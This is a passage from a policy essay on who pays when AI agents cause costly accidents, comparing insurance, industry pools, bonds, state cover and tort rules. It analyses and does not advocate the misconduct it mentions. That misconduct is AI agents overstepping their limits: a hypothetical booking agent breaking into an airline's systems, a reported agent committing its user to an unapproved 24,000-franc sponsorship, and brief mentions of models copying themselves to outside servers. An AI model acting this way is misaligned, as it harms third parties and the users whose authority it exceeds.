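Most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records, which had more to lose and hardly changed their own behaviour. Violations fell partly because the surviving small firms adopted safer practices, but also because some small drillers produced less and those with the worst records left the industry. This fits Shavell's distinction between taking too little care and engaging in too much of a risky activity.

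The blowout figure is the least certain of the three. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so compared statewide totals before and after the law passed. Something else might have made drilling safer at the same time. But the regulator's other rule changes in those years were mostly procedural, and comparing Texas with neighbouring Louisiana reduces the estimated fall only to 51%. For firms leaving the industry and for orphan wells, the comparison with Louisiana gives almost the same results as the Texas data alone.

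The Texas evidence supports the objection to relying on tracing. Before the reform, the state knew who operated the wells, but many small firms still left them for others to clean up. Their behaviour changed when they had to arrange for someone to pay for the cleanup.

The effect may be much larger or smaller for AI agents. Four-fifths of the Texas firms earned less than about $1m a year, and their accidents were common enough for bond sellers to learn from. There is no such record for $10bn accidents caused by agents.

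The bonds did not solve the problem for good. By April 2026, Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Companies often sell their least valuable wells to firms with little revenue, which may partly explain the backlog. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman examine this practice in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*.

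### Could AI companies pay?

How much the objection matters for AI depends on who runs the agents. Trout found that the largest technology firms could survive a $20bn liability, twice the size of the accident in the example, but that many AI start-ups could not. At least one start-up has become far richer since Trout's article appeared in December 2025.

The developer Anthropic was valued at $965bn in June 2026, according to PitchBook (2026). That month, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic could be one of three American companies to list that year at more than $1tn, which no company had ever done on a US exchange. In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141bn and had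 $131bn on hand.

Anthropic could therefore pay a $20bn judgment more than six times over without selling anything. It reported a net loss of about $81bn for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose, and that the company took in $3.9bn more cash than it spent.

A much larger disaster would be harder to pay for, and the money a company has on hand is a poor guide to what victims would receive, because the company may owe others too. The filing also shows about $800bn in commitments to buy computing power. Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt after a $200bn accident, and its suppliers claimed the full $800bn alongside the victims. If there were only the $131bn to share, everyone would receive about 13 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get $26bn in total. This is close to a worst case, because the suppliers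 could rent the computing power to someone else and would then claim less. The court might also give victims shares in a reorganised company.

Cash is also a poor guide to how careful the company will be, because its owners could lose the whole value of their shares, which is several times the $131bn. The size of this potential loss matters most for expensive precautions. Suppose delaying a new model would cost $1bn and lower the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. The delay pays for itself only if the disaster would cost the owners at least $200bn, which is possible for the owners of a $965bn company but not for those of a $20bn one.

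Much of a developer's value consists of the profits investors expect it to make, and a disaster could wipe out much of that value before any court had ruled. Victims could never collect the lost value, but the prospect of losing it would still give the owners a reason to take care, as long as customers and investors would find out whose agent was to blame. Tracing could therefore influence a large developer even when the developer could not pay the full damages.

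Trout lists other reasons a company might be less careful than its wealth suggests. Its managers may be overconfident or expect the government to rescue it. Competition can also make precautions expensive. Anthropic warns in its filing that delaying a model for more safety testing could hurt its position against rivals and its relationships with customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

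The problem is simpler with smaller operators. If a few developers supply agents to many intermediary firms, as Weil and colleagues expect, most of those firms will have assets worth far less than the damage an agent could do. A travel firm with $50m would save only $250,000 a year by halving its chance of causing the $10bn disaster, and an individual user with $100,000 would save $500. A perfect registry could identify both, but the threat of damages would not lead either to spend $30m a year on monitoring.

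### What Anthropic told investors about insurance

Insurance could make up for an operator's lack of assets, but only if insurers can afford the loss. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's filing warns that a severe incident could expose the company to liability for harm that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, lacks the capacity or expertise to cover.

Companies have good legal reasons to list every danger they can think of in a share prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that such an accident is likely. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger. But the filing warns investors not to rely on insurance to protect them from the largest losses.

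Insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A copyright dispute is very different from an accident caused by an agent, and different policies might apply. Still, insurance fell short on a bill less than a sixth of the size of the accident in the example. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit. These could help a business customer that would otherwise go bankrupt, but after a disaster they might also add to the claims on Anthropic's own assets.

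### Harms that no court would be left to judge

Some possible harms are too large for any company to compensate, however wealthy it is. Anthropic's S-1 filing states that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Weil and colleagues point out that no court would be left to award damages after human extinction or a collapse of the legal system. Even with perfect tracing, a company worth $1tn would therefore expect to pay nothing for such harms, the same as a company with no assets.

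The people who run AI companies could still be careful because they would suffer from such a disaster too. But that gives them a reason to consider only their own losses. Liability is supposed to make them consider everyone else's losses as well, and it cannot do that here.

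## The case for compulsory insurance, shared funds and state cover

An operator with $2bn skips the $30m monitoring because its victims would bear four-fifths of a $10bn loss. Several economists and lawyers accept this and want others to put up money before an accident. These could be insurers, competitors, investors or taxpayers, who would then have a reason to check how the operator runs its agents. Most of these schemes collect in advance from a known list of companies, but only some of them need a register of companies more than a way to trace each agent's actions back to its operator.

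### Compulsory cover and minimum assets

A state can make operators prove that they could pay for an accident before they run any agents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares two ways of doing this. A minimum asset requirement bars anyone who owns less than a set amount. The more usual rule lets a party make up the shortfall with liability insurance. If y is its assets, π the premium, c the cover it buys and z the sum the law requires, the party may go ahead only if

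y − π + c ≥ z.

Suppose the law sets z at the full $10bn. The operator with $2bn then needs slightly more than $8bn of cover, for which a fair premium is about $80m a year without the monitoring and $40m with it. Its own $2bn is still at risk, which adds an expected loss of $20m a year without the monitoring and $10m with it. Its total expected cost is therefore $100m a year without the monitoring and $50m with it, the same as for an operator with $10bn of its own. If the law made it insure the whole $10bn, the monitoring would cut the premium from $100m to $50m. Either way, the monitoring saves $50m and costs $30m, so the operator buys it.

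The requirement also affects whether the operator runs its agents at all. Its agents earn $60m a year, but insurance and monitoring together cost $80m, so it stops running them, which is the best outcome for society. An operator whose agents earned $100m would pay for both and keep $20m.

A requirement for full cover would shut out some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks but who cannot afford the premium. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement for individuals may be lower than the full harm. Firms can often borrow against future earnings, so full cover suits them better, provided the insurer can see how much care they take.

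If the insurer cannot tell whether the operator is monitoring, it charges $80m for the $8bn of cover either way. Monitoring would then benefit the operator only by protecting its own assets, which the premium has reduced to $1.92bn. This would save it $9.6m a year, slightly less than the $10m it would save without insurance. Compulsory cover would still drive out operators whose agents earn too little, but it would make those that stayed a little less careful.

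A minimum asset requirement avoids that problem. If the law required slightly more than $6bn in assets, every operator that qualified would pay for the monitoring, as long as victims could always trace the operator responsible. But the rule would exclude every smaller company, including those whose agents are well worth running. Shavell shows that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care operators take, but either may be better when they cannot.

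In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh change Shavell's model so that care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability. It can then be best to ban judgment-proof parties altogether. For AI agents, such care includes the limit on outside systems that would cut the harm from $10bn to $4bn. An insurer that could verify the limit would take $60m a year off the premium for full cover.

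To enforce compulsory liability insurance, a state needs a list of operators, like the one Texas had when it made oil producers post bonds. The insurance also depends on tracing, because the insurer pays only if someone shows that an insured operator's agent did the damage. If tracing usually fails, the premium discount for monitoring no longer covers the cost of monitoring.

### How the nuclear industry shares the cost

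The Price-Anderson Act has governed liability for American nuclear accidents since 1957. It makes the owners of commercial reactors responsible for all damage to the public, up to a limit, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. Putting all the liability for a type of accident on one named party is called channelling. The money comes in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out:

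| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The insurers of the site where the accident happens | $500m |
| Secondary | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, at up to $158m per reactor | $15.0bn |
| Surcharge | The same owners, at up to another 5% | About $0.75bn |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The first two layers come to $15.5bn, and the surcharge raises the total to about $16.3bn. The primary layer is cheap. Its average premium in 2025 was about $1.5m per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay into the secondary layer only after an accident has used up the primary layer.

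In a $10bn accident, the site's insurers would pay $500m and reactor owners would share the remaining $9.5bn, at $100m per reactor. The owner at fault would pay the same amount per reactor as the others. No owner has to pay more than $24.7m a year per reactor, so victims could wait more than four years for the last of the money.

These layers alone give the owner at fault little reason to be careful. Suppose a $30m precaution halved a 1% yearly chance of the accident, as monitoring does for the AI operator. The owner would save $500,000 a year in expected assessments and at most $2.5m on its premium, while the owners of the other 94 reactors would save $47m between them. The owner also has reason to be careful because it would lose its reactor in the accident, but much of the pressure to protect the public has to come from the rest of the industry.

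Nuclear plant owners must carry at least $1.06bn of insurance for damage on their own sites. The only company that now sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers. Members of the mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and got two of the company's top executives dismissed.

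The insurance also worked in a fairly small accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. Claims and legal costs came to about $71m. No accident has reached the secondary layer, so nobody knows how readily the owners would pay.

### A nuclear-style scheme for AI developers

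Trout would apply the same approach to the developers of the most advanced models. They alone would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a cap, and would have to buy insurance. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap would not necessarily favour developers. For the operator with $2bn, a legal cap of $10bn backed by compulsory insurance would put five times as much money at stake.

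Trout expects insurers to pool their money to cover such large risks, as they do for nuclear power. A single pool would have more reason to pay for safety research and inspections, because it would have no competitors to copy its research or lure away its customers. It could also overcharge, so Trout suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer.

The liability cap is the most controversial part of the Price-Anderson Act. Critics regard it as a subsidy because owners do not pay to insure against the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that public damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded $90bn. The Act would limit liability for a similar accident at three American reactors to $47.8bn, and Congress would decide what to do about the rest. Supporters reply that the Act guarantees a source of compensation, which ordinary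 lawsuits might not.

If channelling makes only the developer liable for an AI agent, the travel firm that deploys the booking agent has less reason to watch it, even though the firm knows best which systems the agent can reach. The developer would have to require monitoring in its contracts. Trout argues that this problem matters less over time because deploying organisations can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That may be right about a model that copies itself to outside servers, but it is less convincing when a firm gives an agent more access than it needs.

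A pool of AI developers would also be much smaller than the pool of reactors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues favour a layered scheme, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives their rough figures as about $500m of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If five developers equally shared the $9.5bn left after private cover for a $10bn accident, each would owe $1.9bn, 19 times a reactor's share. That would give them a strong reason to watch one another, but it could also bankrupt the weaker ones.

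*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI with civilian nuclear power, where accidents can also exceed what ordinary compensation could cover. It defends the comparison against critics who point out that AI has no equivalent of the physical limits on nuclear weapons, on the grounds that its model is power generation. It accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear accident.

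Deciding when the insurance should pay is also harder for AI than for nuclear power. A radiation release comes from a licensed plant at a known location, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". CSIS wants the law to define in advance the type of failure and size of loss that would trigger payment, and to name an official who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4bn of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack.

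Channelling liability to developers reduces the tracing needed. Before an accident, the state needs only a list of developers. Afterwards, victims have to show which developer's model the agent ran on, but they don't have to find the organisation that deployed it or the user.

### How ports enforce insurance on oil tankers

Under the international conventions on oil pollution, the registered owner of a tanker is strictly liable for a spill, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. Larger tankers must carry proof of insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. If this does not cover the damage, an international fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea can pay more, up to a further limit. These companies therefore share the cost of accidents on ships they may not own.

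Most large shipowners buy this cover from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutuals owned by their members. If claims exceed premiums, the club can ask its members for more, so a careless member costs the others money. If 20 AI operators like the one in the example formed a club, a $10bn accident would cost each of them $500m. Monitoring by any one member would save the other 19 a total of $47.5m a year, so the club would have good reason to make monitoring a condition of membership.

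Ports enforce the insurance requirement. CSIS notes that tankers need this cover to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply because the ships could not unload.

Airlines and banks could treat AI agents the same way. An agent's ID would carry proof of insurance, and a service would refuse any agent without it. The service would have to be able to link each agent to an insured operator, which a register of companies alone would not allow. But the check would happen before any harm, when an honest operator has good reason to cooperate.

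The drawback is that insurers can stop an activity by withdrawing cover. In March 2026, they withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which made the route too financially risky for shipowners. If airlines and banks admitted only insured agents, a similar withdrawal could halt careful operators as well as reckless ones. Tankers with hidden owners also show that a formal requirement does not always ensure a solvent owner.

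### Making competitors pay the remainder

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman models this on American state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of a failed competitor.

Suppose five developers are equally risky and the one at fault has only $2bn. Its four competitors would owe $2bn each. Monitoring that developer would save each of the five $10m a year. No company would pay the full $30m cost of monitoring alone, but all five would come out ahead if each contributed $6m.

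The scheme therefore depends on competitors agreeing on safety. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, accept outside audits and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. They might need an explicit exemption from competition law, since companies that meet to discuss slowing down risky work could also discuss prices.

Moral hazard is an obvious worry. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the company at fault spend everything it has before the others pay. It would still lose its $2bn, so its incentive to take care would not change. If the others stepped in once it had paid $1bn, the monitoring would save it only $5m a year.

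Friedman would still allow exceptions, for instance if a less scrupulous owner would acquire a company's technology in bankruptcy. The rescued company could repay the money over time.

Dividing the bill among companies may be a bigger problem. Friedman suggests estimating each company's riskiness from measures such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measures reflect how large a company is better than how careful it is, so a developer that paid for excellent monitoring would owe the same share as an equally large one that had none, unless the formula also included safety audit results.

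The shared fund also pays nothing until a court has held one of the developers liable. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if such rulings were rare. In the example, if victims could trace an accident to a developer only 40% of the time, the monitoring would save the five developers a combined $20m a year, which is too little for even a perfectly coordinated group to adopt it.

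### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' deposits. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return for taking on the risk. If a defined disaster happened, the entity would release some or all of the deposits to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that money.

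Victims can be paid even if the developer is bankrupt by then, because the money is there from the start. The yearly payment would depend on an independent safety rating, so a careful developer would pay less.

This protection is expensive. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the deposit a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, for a total of 10% to 14%. In the $10bn example, the expected loss is 1%, so the same formula gives a yearly cost of $500m to $700m, five to seven times the fair premium. Monitoring would halve that cost, but an operator whose agents earn $60m still could not afford it.

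The bonds would therefore start small. Five large developers each paying $10m a year could support deposits of $350m to $500m. The proposal's hoped-for size is $3bn to $5bn within years, at most half of the $10bn loss. A single operator with a $500m bond would save at most $17.5m a year on the bond by monitoring its agents. Even with the $10m saved by protecting its own assets, the savings would not cover the cost of monitoring.

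The price is high partly because of when the losses would occur. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, but a disaster caused by AI would probably push down the value of AI companies just as bondholders lost their deposits. Some investors might offset this by betting against technology shares.

How much tracing a bond needs depends on what triggers the payout. A court judgment against the developer requires tracing the harm all the way back to that developer, and could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set threshold, is faster to establish but may not match the harm that victims suffer. A third kind of bond pays when total losses from AI across the industry pass a certain level. This removes the need to work out whose agent was responsible, but someone still has to decide which losses AI caused. It also means that one developer's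 carelessness raises the bill for all of them, which weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

### The state as insurer

Governments have often taken on risks that private insurers would not. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombings in London led the companies that insure other insurers to withdraw cover, and the United States created a terrorism insurance programme in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think AI needs similar preparation. They warn that a disaster that did about $100bn of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew cover and triggered a slowdown.

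Free state cover can make the incentive problem worse. Suppose an operator had to insure only the first $500m of a $10bn accident and the government covered the rest. The fair premium would be $5m a year without the monitoring and $2.5m with it, so the operator would not spend $30m on monitoring. CSIS reports evidence that the terrorism programme has created this kind of moral hazard. It proposes that the government pay only after private insurers and the AI industry have lost substantial sums, and that the scheme wait until there is better data on losses.

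In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes requiring any developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power to pay the government a risk-based fee for state cover. Trout notes that governments are already exposed to AI catastrophes, because they cannot credibly promise to leave victims without help or to let a critical industry collapse.

In the example, the fee would be $100m a year without the monitoring and $50m with it, however little the operator owned. Because the developer pays before anything happens, the fee would make the riskier choice more expensive even for catastrophes that left no court to award damages. Nobody could collect the insurance after human extinction, and Trout acknowledges that the fee would then be a tax on risk.

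The fee is hard to set. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents estimate the risk and predict what others will say, and the largest rewards go to those whose estimates are more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

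Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. If the experts put the yearly chance of the $10bn accident at 2% instead of 1%, the fee would rise by $100m, and there would be no record of past disasters to show which estimate was right.

The fee must also depend on the precautions an operator takes. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear plants paid for government cover because they were based on maximum power output, so a plant that took other precautions paid no less. A fee based only on the computing power used in training would have the same weakness, because it would not reward an operator for monitoring agents after training. The survey would therefore have to cover each developer's safety practices as well.

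To charge this fee, the government needs to know who is training large models, but it doesn't need to trace agents to their operators. It could collect the money even if no agent ever caused harm. Trout would use some of it to match private contributions to safety research, with more matching money for projects that attract many contributors.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil instead proposes that courts add punitive damages to what companies owe for smaller accidents, so that companies pay for the disasters they risked while they can still afford to. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

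In this example, the operator with $2bn again also has a 20% yearly chance of a $200m accident, and victims always trace it. The $10bn disaster leaves an expected $80m a year in damages that the operator could not pay. A court could recover this by adding $400m in punitive damages to each smaller accident, since 20% of $400m is $80m. Each smaller accident would then cost the operator $600m, which it can afford.

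If the monitoring halves the chance of both accidents, it now saves the operator $70m a year, which equals the reduction in expected harm. But the operator would also spend up to $60m a year on a measure that halved only the smaller accidents, though it would be worth only $20m to society. A measure that halved only the chance of the disaster would still save the operator no more than $10m.

Companies might therefore get rid of the warning signs without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges this risk in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes basing the award largely on how much preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the chance of the disaster. Courts would need good technical evidence to judge this.

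Trout doubts that courts could use punitive damages for minor accidents to make companies guard against catastrophe. Judges and juries would have to guess at the link between a minor accident and a catastrophe, and their estimates would vary widely. Companies might respond by spending more on lawyers than on safety. The awards might also violate the constitutional right to due process, since American courts have never used punitive damages in this way.

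Another gap, which Weil (2024) identifies in *The limits of liability*, is that some disasters may happen without any smaller accident first, which would leave courts with nothing to punish. Besides punitive damages, Weil proposes strict liability and insurance requirements that increase as models gain more dangerous abilities, according to a summary of a talk by Weil in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. In places that forbid insurance against punitive damages, however, a company would have to pay those awards itself.

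Weil's scheme depends on tracing more than any of the others, because somebody has to link even a modest accident to the responsible company and then show what the accident reveals about that company's other agents.

### Operators on no list

An operator that never registers will not buy compulsory insurance or contribute to an industry fund. If such an operator's agents cause the $10bn accident, victims' chances of compensation depend partly on whether the operator was using a listed developer's model, perhaps through a stolen account, or a downloaded model made by a developer outside the scheme.

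| Scheme | Agent uses a listed developer's model | Agent uses a model from outside the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover for operators | No policy pays for the operator | No policy pays for the operator |
| Nuclear-style liability for developers | The developer's insurers and the industry pool pay | Nobody in the pool owes anything |
| Shared residual liability | Competitors pay only if a court holds the developer liable and it cannot pay | Competitors owe nothing |
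| Bond that pays on industry-wide losses | Pays if total losses are high enough | Pays if the bond's terms count these losses |
| State insurer charging developers | Pays if the developer is liable | The government decides whether to help |
| Punitive damages | A court could punish the developer for earlier near misses | Nothing, unless victims find someone with assets |

A register of developers is quite useful when the operator is missing but the model is known, and much less useful when the model also comes from outside the scheme. An industry-wide bond or a government might still pay the victims, but neither would have given the unlisted operator a reason to be careful. Funds that compensate the victims of unknown parties have the same problem.

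Expensive insurance also gives operators a reason not to register. A registered operator pays $80m a year for full cover and monitoring. An unregistered operator with $2bn pays for neither and expects to lose only $20m a year in damages, even if victims always trace it, so it saves $60m a year.

The state could remove that advantage by catching unregistered operators before an accident. If it caught one in ten of them each year, a fine of more than $600m would make registration cheaper than staying unregistered, and an operator with $2bn could pay it. The evidence would have to come from the agents' ordinary activity, such as a bank or an airline noticing that an agent had no registered operator. Records linking individual agents to their operators can therefore help an insurance scheme even when the insurance requires only a list of companies.

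A country could not enforce fines against an operator whose people and assets are all abroad. Weil notes that foreign developers would still be liable for harm they do in a country with strict rules, but that its courts may struggle to collect if the developer owns little there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments.

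## Whether tracing to the deploying organisation is enough

Compulsory insurance and industry funds can operate with a list of companies, and most victims would be satisfied with a company to sue. The airline whose reservation system went down could stop once it had found the travel firm that ran the booking agent, or it could also look for the traveller whose request for a cheap route to Lisbon prompted the agent to act. Few victims would recover much money from individual users, but making those users traceable might require millions of ordinary people to identify themselves before using an agent.

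### The case for stopping at the organisation

Suppose the outage costs the airline $40m. A travel firm with assets of $50m could pay all of it, while a traveller with $100,000 could pay 0.25%.

The firm could also have done more than the traveller to prevent the accident. The traveller typed one sentence, while the firm decided which systems the agent could reach, wrote its standing instructions and could halt it. The firm can correct a mistake for every customer at once, whereas 200,000 travellers would each have to notice the danger separately.

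Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, proposes dividing liability by how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy the harm. A court could ask who had seen the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the money and technical staff to act. Kolt considers this more practical than dividing liability by blame, because everyone involved with an autonomous agent can blame the agent. By these criteria, an organisation would nearly always bear more liability than an individual user, although the developer may bear more than the travel firm.

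An insurer could also write one policy for the firm more easily than 200,000 small ones for its customers, and could inspect the firm's monitoring before setting a price.

Users could still be held responsible. Once the firm has paid, it can seek repayment from a customer who caused the harm on purpose, because it has that customer's payment details and messages. It can also close the customer's account. The airline needs none of this information, just as a person whose gate is hit by a delivery van needs only the name of the delivery company.

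Making the firm pay also leaves it free to choose how to control its customers. It might check passports, watch for suspicious requests or limit what the agent can do. A law requiring every user to register would impose one of those methods on every firm, including those whose agents can do little damage.

### The case for going on to the user

When harm is deliberate, the user is the person to deter. A criminal who owns nothing has little to fear from a claim for damages, but can still go to prison. If the only penalty is a closed account, the criminal can open another with a different company. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators want users and makers of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models.

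An organisation that has to pay for every misuse may also withdraw services that do more good than harm. For example, a company might offer agents that test computer networks for weaknesses. The service is worth $50m a year, with $10m going to the company as profit and $40m to its honest customers. Criminals also use it to do an expected $20m of damage a year. Society gains a net $30m a year, but if the company were liable for all the damage, it would lose $10m a year and stop offering the service.

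If the police could trace and prosecute criminal users, and this deterred 60% of the misuse, the expected damage would fall to $8m. The company would then keep $2m a year and continue the service. Society would gain $42m, before subtracting the cost of checking identities and prosecuting people.

The company might achieve the same result without any new law by selling the service only to customers whose identity it has checked. This is a good argument against having the state register all users, but somebody would still have to know who the users are.

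A negligence rule would also reduce the pressure to withdraw the service, because a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing. Victims would then have only the criminal to pursue, so they would need the user's name. How far victims need to trace therefore depends partly on the liability rule, since they could stop at the organisation if it were strictly liable for what its customers do. The Institute for Law & AI warns that AI could lead liability law to penalise the wrong actors and leave victims uncompensated.

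The remaining argument is that some people run agents on their own computers, using models that anyone can download. No organisation deploys these agents, so a system that traces agents only to the deploying organisation would not identify the people running them.

### Treating an agent like an employee

American law already has rules for people who act through others. Kolt takes two from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of case law, as models for AI agents, but doesn't assume that courts would apply them directly.

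The rule on authority makes a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, liable for wrongs that the principal authorised or later approved. This fits a customer who orders an agent to attack a hospital. It fits the travel firm less well, because the firm authorised a search for fares and never approved a break-in.

An incident involving the World Economic Forum in Davos shows how quickly an agent can exceed its authority. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot there, or at least some meetings. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The organisers had no trouble finding him, because the agent had been negotiating on his behalf, but he had not approved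 the deal and did not have the money for it.

Vicarious liability for employees covers more than the rule on authority, since an employer can be liable for something it told the employee not to do. Courts distinguish a "detour", in which the employee strays slightly but is still doing the employer's work, from a "frolic", in which the employee pursues private business. Yao would apply this distinction to agents that depart from their task. An agent that breaks into an airline's system to find a lower fare is still looking for a fare, so a court could reasonably call it a detour and hold the travel firm liable.

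Vicarious liability also usually depends on how much control one party has over another. Kolt warns that this could reward operators for leaving their agents unsupervised, because less control would mean less liability.

A rule on negligent supervision avoids that problem. It makes a principal liable for carelessness in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". If the travel firm gave its agent unnecessary access and assigned nobody to watch it, the firm itself would be at fault for failing to control the agent. The airline would not have to show that anyone authorised the break-in. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for everyone who designs, deploys or supervises an agent, so a developer could be liable for careless training and the firm for careless monitoring.

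This rule may not cover very unusual accidents. Courts limit it to harm that the principal could have foreseen, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Yao cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's answer that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when a particular one is not. Yao accepts this as a basis for a duty of care but points out that it does not settle how a court should divide the blame between the firm, the developer and the user.

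Human agents with special skills have to meet a higher standard of care. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a model adapted for airline bookings would face a stricter test than a general one doing the same job. Kolt worries that rich developers would avoid making specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies, which might build them less safely. Tracing would still lead to an organisation, but one with less money.

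### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, none of these parties can escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed AB 316, which bars that defence, in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code and applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm.

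Therefore, neither the travel firm, the developer nor the traveller could defeat the airline's claim by arguing that breaking in was the agent's own choice.

The text on FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* page still allows other defences. The firm could argue that its conduct did not cause the outage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the developer was more at fault. The airline also needs a legal basis for its claim, such as the general duty to take ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out in its analysis of the bill. AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable, and Yao adds that it does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

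AB 316 helps mainly at the judgment stage, after the airline has found somebody to sue. It does not help identify an operator, and it gives no reason to prefer the organisation over the user.

### Proposals to make developers pay

Several American proposals would put more of the burden on developers. The most ambitious in Congress is the draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

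That description fits the airline case closely. The airline is a third party, and neither the travel firm nor the traveller intended a break-in. The airline could seek compensation directly from the developer, which probably has far more money than the firm. But the description doesn't seem to cover an attack on a hospital that a customer ordered, because the user intended the action.

The outline announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties for violations. Governments normally keep such penalties, so the penalties would deter developers without compensating victims. The proposal would let states adopt stronger protections.

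Another member of Congress, Lori Trahan, has proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's model state legislation, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), goes further and would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect in the model or the absence of human control.

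If these rules apply, victims have less reason to trace the user, and sometimes the deploying organisation too. The rules may also change the industry. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could push developers into their customers' markets and curtail open-source AI. A developer liable for a travel firm's bookings might prefer to run the booking service itself. This would make tracing simpler, because the developer and the deploying organisation would be the same company, but it would leave fewer independent firms.

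### Europe's rule for sellers that cannot name a supplier

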